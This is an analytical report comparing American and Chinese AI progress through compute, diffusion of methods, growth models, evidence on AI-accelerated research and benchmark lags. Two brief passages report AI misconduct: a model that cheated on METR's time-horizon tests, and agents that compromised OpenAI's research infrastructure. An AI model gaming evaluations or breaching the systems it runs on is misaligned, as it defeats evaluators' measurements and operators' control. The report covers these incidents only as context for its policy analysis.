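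### What a follower gains from public methods

If a follower can use every new method immediately, faster progress in efficiency shortens its time lag. Suppose it has a sixth of the leader's compute, and neither side's compute grows. The lag then depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls:

| Annual fall in compute needed | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 20 months |
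| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 12 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 8 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 5 months |

The follower never catches up, because the leader uses the same methods on six times as much compute. But the follower and poorer developers reach each level of performance with a shorter delay after the leader. At the sixfold annual rate, a model that takes $1 billion of compute to train today would cost about $170 million in a year and $28 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper. Pilz and colleagues call this wider access the "access effect", and they call the leader's use of the same methods to build something better the "performance effect".

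### Secret methods

Secrecy delays the follower's access to each new method. In the simple case above, a six-month delay lengthens the lag from 12 months to 18. The lag then stays at 18 months as long as the delay stays the same. Secrecy would widen the gap year after year only if methods took longer and longer to spread.

AI companies think their methods are worth hiding. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kaplan likewise says that laboratories rarely share data on their models' prediction error. Neither example shows how long these methods stay secret.

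OpenAI kept secret how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DeepSeek then published its own method, which other developers could copy.

Secrecy looks more important after Kaplan's disclosure than it did when outsiders assumed the best models needed far more compute. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak, and large training runs often achieve about 40% of that. At that rate, Huawei's Horinger campus, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. If Chinese developers had Anthropic's methods and data, a shortage of chips wouldn't stop them from training models like most of those Anthropic released in 2026. It would still limit how many experiments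 they could run to find the next improvement, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

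## Mathematical models of when a lead widens or closes

Extra chips push the leader further ahead, while the spread of its methods helps the follower catch up. Mathematical models can show which effect is larger under given conditions. Most of their inputs are guesses, so they are better at showing what a claim about leads depends on than at predicting how large a lead will be. The models below cover only how good each side's AI is, not how soon its military uses it.

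### Falling costs on fixed budgets

Pilz and colleagues start with the money i that a developer invests in training compute. The performance p of the resulting model is

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h is hardware price performance, which turns dollars into operations, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which turns operations into performance. On a graph of performance against investment, progress in either shifts the whole curve to the left (the access effect) and upwards (the performance effect). The leftward shift can be large: training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

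Pilz and colleagues drew only schematic curves, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a training run, and a new capability costs $1 billion today. If the cost falls sixfold a year, the second developer can afford the capability in 15 months and the third in just under four years. By then, the richest developer is spending 1,000 times as much as the third on something better. The two poorer developers eventually get every capability, but each stays the same number of months behind the richest.

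This result holds only if budgets stay constant, all developers get new methods and chips at the same time, and each developer uses only the models it trains itself. None of these conditions is quite true. The lead grows if the richest developer increases its spending faster than the others, keeps its methods secret or designs better chips for its own use. It shrinks if others can rent the leader's model, download it or steal it. Renting is the least secure option for a rival country, because the leader can cut off access.

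A ceiling on performance also closes the gap. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget gains almost nothing on that task. But when two sides compete directly, a tiny advantage can matter a lot. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a marginally faster trader can take the profit. Some military contests, such as a drone trying to get past a jammer, probably work the same way.

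### Diminishing returns to compute

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares a follower on a fixed budget with a leader whose spending grows every year. It uses a simple relationship between training compute C and prediction error L:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

The 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of compute can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each doubling of compute cuts the rest by about 10%, so each doubling removes less error than the one before.

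Both developers benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold. The leader's spending also grows 3.57-fold a year, which brings its total growth to 14-fold. After t years, the gap in error is

1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155),

where C₀ is the compute they both start with. For a starting budget of $1,000, or about 10^20 operations, the gap develops like this:

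| Years | Ratio of effective compute | Follower's removable error | Leader's removable error | Gap in error | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 113 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The gap in error peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, but the timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

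Meanwhile, the follower falls further behind in time, by almost six months every year. Its error approaches the leader's only because both are approaching zero. After 20 years, the leader would be spending over $100 trillion on one training run, roughly the size of the world economy. Its spending would have to slow down long before then, which would help the follower.

China has far more to spend than a developer with $1,000, so suppose instead that the follower always has a sixth of the leader's compute and that both grow at the same rate. The follower's removable error is then always 32% higher than the leader's. As both errors shrink, the absolute difference between them shrinks too, even though the time lag stays the same.

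The argument therefore assumes that models with similar prediction error are similarly useful. *Meek Models* concedes that this assumption may not hold in competitive settings. It also leaves open whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things it wouldn't learn by imitating human text.

Fogelson and colleagues, including everyone who made the original argument, later worked out which measures of performance converge. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually shrinks to zero and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. Nearly all measures without a limit are meek only if they grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In the example above, the logarithm of effective compute ends up growing about 1.9 times as fast for the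 leader as for the follower. Taking the logarithm again turns that steady ratio into a steady difference, so the gap in a measure that follows log log C settles at a fixed size. If a measure grows faster than log log C, the gap keeps widening. Scores on a capability index rise roughly with log C, which is much faster, so in this example the leader's advantage grows by the same number of points every year.

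The same model can be meek on one measure and mighty on another. Suppose a task has n steps, and a model makes a mistake on each step with probability ε. The longest task it can finish with probability q has about

n = −ln(q) / ε

steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Success on a task of fixed length can't exceed 100% and is therefore meek, but the length of task has no limit. If the error per step is proportional to the removable errors in the table, the leader can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower's after three years, 7 times as long after ten and 52 times as long after twenty.

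Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe one software engineer who checks an AI model's work every few hours and another who wants to hand over the longest task possible. The first will eventually notice little difference between the leader's model and the follower's, but the second will always notice one. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, which is enough for most people, but it would still lose to a stronger program. The framework applies to such contests only indirectly, through win rates, because the result depends on both players' abilities.

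What export controls can achieve depends on whether a capability has an upper limit. If it does, slowing a rival's compute growth delays it but doesn't stop it from catching up. If extra performance remains valuable, controls can maintain a gap indefinitely. Even if the gap eventually closes, it widens first, and the widening could last longer than a government's planning horizon.

### When AI does AI research

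So far, progress in methods has been an external input to the model. Adding AI's effect on AI research shows when a lead would compound as Anthropic expects.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the condition for accelerating progress from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, so that twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

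Suppose that AI models do all the research. The labour they supply is the compute C they run on multiplied by their efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k C^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without any extra compute or people. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. This relationship is usually written as the returns parameter r = λ/β, a definition that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that when r is above 1, a doubling of research effort leads to more than enough progress to double it again. When r is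 below 1, each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round requires.

(Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at exactly the same point.)

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, express the same condition in terms of doubling times. In the simple case above, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last if r is 0.8, and 6% less time if r is 1.2.

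What does this do to a lead? Suppose two countries start with equally efficient AI, but the leader has six times the compute and neither learns anything from the other. Compute stays constant in both, λ is 0.5, and the leader's first doubling takes a year. After ten years:

| r | Leader's gain in efficiency | Follower's gain | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 174-fold | 12-fold | 14 |
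| 1.0 | 1,024-fold | 17-fold | 60 |
| 1.2 | 19,700-fold | 23-fold | 870 |

The ratio grows in every row, including the one where progress is slowing. A lead can therefore grow without an intelligence explosion, though it grows far more with one. Whatever the value of r, the follower takes √6, or about 2.4, times as long as the leader to reach a given level.

The result is different if the follower has as much compute as the leader but started six months later. It then goes through the same stages and stays six months behind. If r is above 1, the leader makes more progress in each successive six months, so the ratio between them grows, and if r is below 1, the ratio shrinks. Ord argues that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In this simple case, the ratio does grow when r is above 1, but the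 lag stays at six months.

Several things could keep r below 1 or lower it over time. Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving labour a weight α, so that r = λα/β. If α is one half, an r of 1.6 falls to 0.8. They also assume that r drops with every doubling and reaches zero at some ultimate limit on software, where the follower could catch up. Tadepalli shows that two separate returns have to exceed 1, one from running AI researchers more cheaply and the other from AI being able to do a larger share of research tasks. If only the first is high enough, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If only the second is high enough, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's simulations, the chance that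 both conditions hold is about even.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that fully automating research isn't sufficient for acceleration, because ideas might become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time, since a developer may have to train and test a new model. When r is above 1, Jones's equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date, but this can't happen if every round takes some minimum time, such as a month. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

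In this model, more compute (C) speeds up progress but doesn't change r, because C appears in the growth rate but not in the condition λ > β. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model and extends it to several developers that learn from each other. Burtsev divides the boost that a small improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, improvements amplify themselves.

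Suppose this number is 0.8 within each of two similar countries, and improvements that cross the border add 0.3. Neither country would amplify its own progress alone, but together they have 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so progress accelerates in both. One country's advantage over the other depends on the difference, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it fades. AI progress can therefore speed up while the gap closes, if enough of it spreads between the countries.

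### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this spread directly. The leader's capability is F and the follower's is F_B, both on an index that runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. While the follower is behind, its progress is

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B),

where δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. The main conditions are easier to see if both sides work at a constant speed. If the leader advances by v a month, the follower's own research adds a, and the gap is G, then

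dG/dt = v − a − δG.

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at G* = (v − a)/δ. The gap widens if it starts below G* and narrows if it starts above.

For example, suppose that the leader gains 10 points a month on some index and starts 60 points, or six months, ahead:

| δ per month | Follower's own progress (points a month) | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months | Eventual result |
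|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 60 | 60 | Holds at 60 |
| 5% | 4 | 87 | 102 | Widens to 120 |
| 0% | 4 | 132 | 204 | Widens without limit |
| 20% | 4 | 33 | 30 | Closes to 30 |
| 10% | 2 | 74 | 78 | Widens to 80 |
| 10% | 7 | 39 | 33 | Closes to 30 |
| 10% | 12 | 4 | −20 | Follower overtakes in month 14 |

In the first row, the follower gains 4 points a month from its own research and another 6 from learning from the leader, so it exactly keeps pace. It overtakes only when its own research is faster than the leader's progress, because it can no longer learn from the leader once it has caught up.

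Dividing the final gap by the leader's speed gives the final lag in months:

lag = (1 − a/v) / δ.

If AI progress becomes twice as fast in both countries and δ stays the same, the gap in the first row grows from 60 points to 120, but the lag is still six months. The lag can't settle above 1/δ, so with δ at 10%, even a follower that does no research of its own ends up no more than ten months behind. In this model, the lag grows without limit only if the follower stops learning from the leader and its own research is slower.

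A leader that stops keeps its lead for longer than the lag suggests. If the gap is G₀ when it stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ.

In the first row of the table, this is 9.2 months, not six. The follower initially gains 10 points a month, but that slows towards 4 as the gap closes and it has less to learn.

In Gan's main scenario, a follower is six months behind the leader and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both numbers are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements of China or any other country. Gan also assumed that compute doubles every six months, then chose δ and the speed of the follower's own research to fit the scenario. This gave a δ of 10.6% a month and implied that diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress.

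The 81% is very sensitive to the assumed lag. In the constant-speed version of the model, if catching up takes 12 months, diffusion provides 94% of progress with a four-month lag, about 80% with a six-month lag, and 58% with an eight-month lag. Under the formula, diffusion would contribute nothing if catching up took no longer than the lag itself.

Gan also considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 4.4 months through its own research alone, since this case assumes no diffusion. It needs less than six months because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. Like the 12 months, this figure follows from the chosen scenario and is not an estimate for real countries.

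The model also allows a rough comparison between restricting a follower's chips and protecting the leader's methods. In the main scenario, the follower catches up in 12 months. Gan represents better security around methods by halving δ, which raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Gan represents chip restrictions in two ways. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. This doesn't show that security is the better policy, because the changes differ in size and Gan doesn't model their cost or feasibility.

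Treating δ as independent of the follower's chips probably makes hardware restrictions look weaker than they are. A developer that copies a method still has to train a model with it, so a shortage of compute could slow its copying as well as its own research. If tighter restrictions cut δ from 10% to 5% in the example above, the lag would grow from six to 12 months even if the follower's own research didn't slow.

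## Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research

A lead in AI compounds most strongly if better models speed up the research that produces their successors. AI already does a good deal of that research at the leading American companies. It is harder to tell how much this has sped up progress, and most of the evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish.

### What agents do inside the companies

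OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, it examined the work its researchers hand to agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks. It estimated that in October, agents working unaided completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users run up agent bills of $23,000 a day.

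*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI makes such estimates. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear, which could bias the success rate in either direction. Researchers may also stop giving agents the kinds of tasks they do badly, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may assign harder tasks, which would lower the rate.

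Even an accurate success rate is of little use for estimating the speed of progress. Suppose researchers hand over half their work, and agents complete 46% of that half without taking any human time. The researchers save 23% of their time, so they get about 1.3 times as much done, or less if they have to check the results. Checking is often necessary. METR's *Notes* describes a test in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that recent agents wrote and that passed a benchmark's automatic checks.

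OpenAI also measures activity. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and experiments per researcher had reached a record high. But the company's compute had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without the agents. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

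### How much faster researchers work

More direct evidence comes from a controlled trial in early 2025, in which METR randomly chose the tasks on which 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used models that are now very old, and part of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI. METR has not been able to get an equally clean result for newer models, because developers now dislike working without AI so much that they won't take part in a proper trial.

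Surveys give much higher numbers. Engineers and researchers told METR that AI roughly doubled their output. The median answer in Anthropic's own survey in March 2026 was a fourfold increase, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a 12-fold increase with internal models. The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust these answers. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asks Anthropic to publish the wording of the fourfold survey and how long people spent answering it.

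Kwa avoids self-reports by starting with code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and U is the increase in a researcher's total output. If β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes.

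The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the extra code. In METR's trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimated speed-up to about twofold. Researchers may also write programs of little value that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree.

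### Whether capabilities are improving faster

If AI is speeding up research, capabilities should be improving faster than they used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. That is too early for AI's help with research to be a likely cause. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which probably explain most of it.

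Epoch AI tested this more carefully in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fitted eight types of curve to the early data on each of four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted the later data. It found that progress had accelerated on three of the measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

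METR's time horizon, the other widely used measure, is the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's tasks are mainly in software, and it pays skilled people to attempt most of them and times their work. It then fits a logistic curve to how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

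According to METR, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. For models released since 2023, METR's revised estimate is a doubling every 4.3 months, or about a sevenfold increase each year. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

METR's time-horizon measure became unreliable just as AI began to do more research. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR could therefore say only that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

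A more basic objection is that the benchmark tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% reliability with companies' records of real work. For the same models, estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's records implied and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizon implied by OpenAI's records was roughly 12 minutes. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work wouldn't affect the growth rate either, but Naam found that OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

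The most direct evidence of recent acceleration comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

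Outsiders can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and the result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Adding internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump less plausible. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, saying in a public document in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document.

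AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, but the evidence fits a factor of 1.3 about as well as a factor of 3. METR says neither figure would surprise it.

### The bottleneck argument

Faster researchers don't make research faster by the same factor, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

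With compute unchanged, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast speed up research only 1.8-fold. Better methods are also only part of AI progress, since developers improve models by spending more on compute and data too. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share that comes from better methods at around 60 or 80%. If it is 70%, and AI doesn't affect the rest, the speed-ups shrink like this:

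| Researchers' speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

On these assumptions, overall progress doubles only if researchers work about five times as fast. A similar calculation by Cotra gives four to nine times. Cotra thinks the figure at Anthropic may now be closer to ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers then need more and more help to keep up the pace.

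This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of 2.5. AI may have improved a lot between the second quarter and October, or it may help with much more than coding. Or AI may have sped up Anthropic's progress by less than METR's central estimate. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the redacted evidence.

In the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, when one input is short, adding more of the others doesn't help, as with left and right shoes. Kwa shows that this can't be true of coding and the rest of a researcher's job. If coding took half of researchers' time and could increase only in step with their other work, making it instant would at most double the amount of code they produced. At Anthropic, the amount of code rose eightfold. Longer code could account for some of that rise, but probably not all.

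Compute is a more serious constraint. In August, OpenAI moved its new Astra model to more secure systems, and the compute its researchers used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, which suggests that researchers had more experiments to run than their compute allowed.

One reply is that compute keeps growing. By Greenblatt's rule, tripling compute every year makes research 1.6 times faster each year, even if researchers get no faster. AI can also remove smaller bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix failed experiments, and attendance has fallen as agents have taken over this work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted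 METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks.

Tests in the physical world are harder to speed up than tests of software. A developer can check a program in minutes, but a navy has to take a new sonar classifier to sea to find out whether it works. Even if AI research accelerates a lot, military applications that need field trials may improve more slowly.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Once AI does all the research, progress will accelerate only if the returns parameter r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations, with a median of 1.2. That range is wide enough to allow either a rapid slowdown or an intelligence explosion.

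The uncertainty comes from both halves of the calculation. If efficiency and research effort have each grown at a steady rate, r is the number of doublings of efficiency a year divided by the number of doublings of effort. Three estimates of the annual gain in efficiency give very different results:

| Annual gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles once a year | r if effort doubles twice a year |
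|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Nobody has a good measure of research effort. Estimates of its growth are lower if they count only researchers and leave out the compute used for experiments, which has grown quickly. If compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour reduces an r of 1.3 to 0.7. Past data may not be a good guide either if the easiest ideas have already been found.

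The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show that r is above 1. As AI takes over more research tasks, research effort jumps, and progress speeds up for a while even if r is 0.8. Distinguishing a temporary boost from a self-sustaining one would take several years of data, or a period in which automation was nearly complete.

### Which country gains first

Companies use their best models internally before they release them. Rivals can't rent or distil an unreleased model, so the country whose companies have the best internal models, currently the United States, should get the research benefit first.

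There is little evidence yet that AI's effect on research speed has widened the gap between countries. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. That might mean Anthropic is increasing its lead, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may also have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The comparison also groups Chinese developers with Anthropic's American competitors. The detailed records of research speed come from American companies, so they can't show how much Chinese developers' research is sped up by their own models or by public American ones.

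The leader also encounters the dangers first. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Pauses like this offset some of the time that AI saves. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

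A research advantage could also exist for a year or more without showing up in the model lag. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader's progress suddenly becomes 1.9 times as fast:

| Follower's new speed, relative to its old one | Lag after 1 year | Lag after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no benefit from AI) | 9.4 months | 15.1 months |
| 1.4 | 6.8 months | 10.0 months |
| 1.9 (same benefit as the leader) | 3.7 months | 3.7 months |

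In the middle row, the follower gets less than half the leader's boost, but its lag is slightly shorter after a year than at the start. This happens because the lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, and the leader's recent progress has been fast. If the leader's progress did speed up in late 2025, the lag could stay roughly constant through 2026 even if the leader had a research advantage that was about to widen the gap.

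## Test results comparing American and Chinese models

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models between one and eight months behind the best American ones. The range is wide mainly because analysts use different tests and different methods of converting scores into a time gap.

### The main measurements

Epoch AI has the longest record of comparing American and Chinese models. On its capability index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

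CAISI found a similar lag in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks it had committed to in advance. Overall, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test:

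| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| PhD-level science | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| Software engineering (public) | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering (private) | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (semi-private) | 79% | no result | 46% |
| Cyber | 71% | 32% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 34 points behind on the private one, which CAISI wrote. DeepSeek may have trained its model on problems like those in the public test. But GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, dropped by slightly more from the public test to the private one, so the public test may be bad at distinguishing good models from very good ones. Either way, a developer that reports mostly public tests will report a small gap.

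### Why 460 points and 2.7% don't conflict

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a much smaller gap using scores from Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7% (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*).

On Arena's scale, a lead of d points means that the leader wins a share of votes equal to

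1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a gap of 39 points, the leading model wins about 56% of votes. In May 2023, the gap was over 300 points, which corresponds to winning about 85% of votes. By this measure, American and Chinese models have converged a lot.

CAISI's scale measures success on tasks rather than votes. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance.

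Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. Many of the questions people ask on Arena are easy enough for any leading model to answer well, so votes partly reflect style. CAISI's harder tasks have right and wrong answers, so good writing doesn't make up for failing them.

The 2.7% is not a meaningful measure of the gap, and neither would a percentage on Epoch AI's index be. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage gap would fall to 1.6% without changing any predicted vote.

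Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm for investors, also estimates the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) lists the firm's estimates as 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

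If these percentages compare average test scores, they will shrink as both countries' models approach full marks. Suppose the leader scores 80% and the follower 68%, which is 15% lower. Later they score 95% and 92%, a gap of about 3%. The percentage gap has fallen by almost four-fifths, but the leader's odds of success have fallen only from 1.9 to 1.7 times the follower's.

### Kimi K3

The argument over method intensified on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX had released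 new models.

A pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways:

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's method, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI's method, trend lines | 6.1 |
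| Forward lag to Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are among Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch AI's method covers more kinds of problem and, unlike the index, adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark. On advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The shorter lags might therefore matter more to an armed force that wants help with routine programming, while the longer ones might matter more to one with unusual, difficult problems.

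The last row is a forecast. Mythos Preview was well above the earlier American trend, so Chinese models may take much longer to match it than the backward lag suggests. If the Chinese trend continues, they will match it in March 2027.

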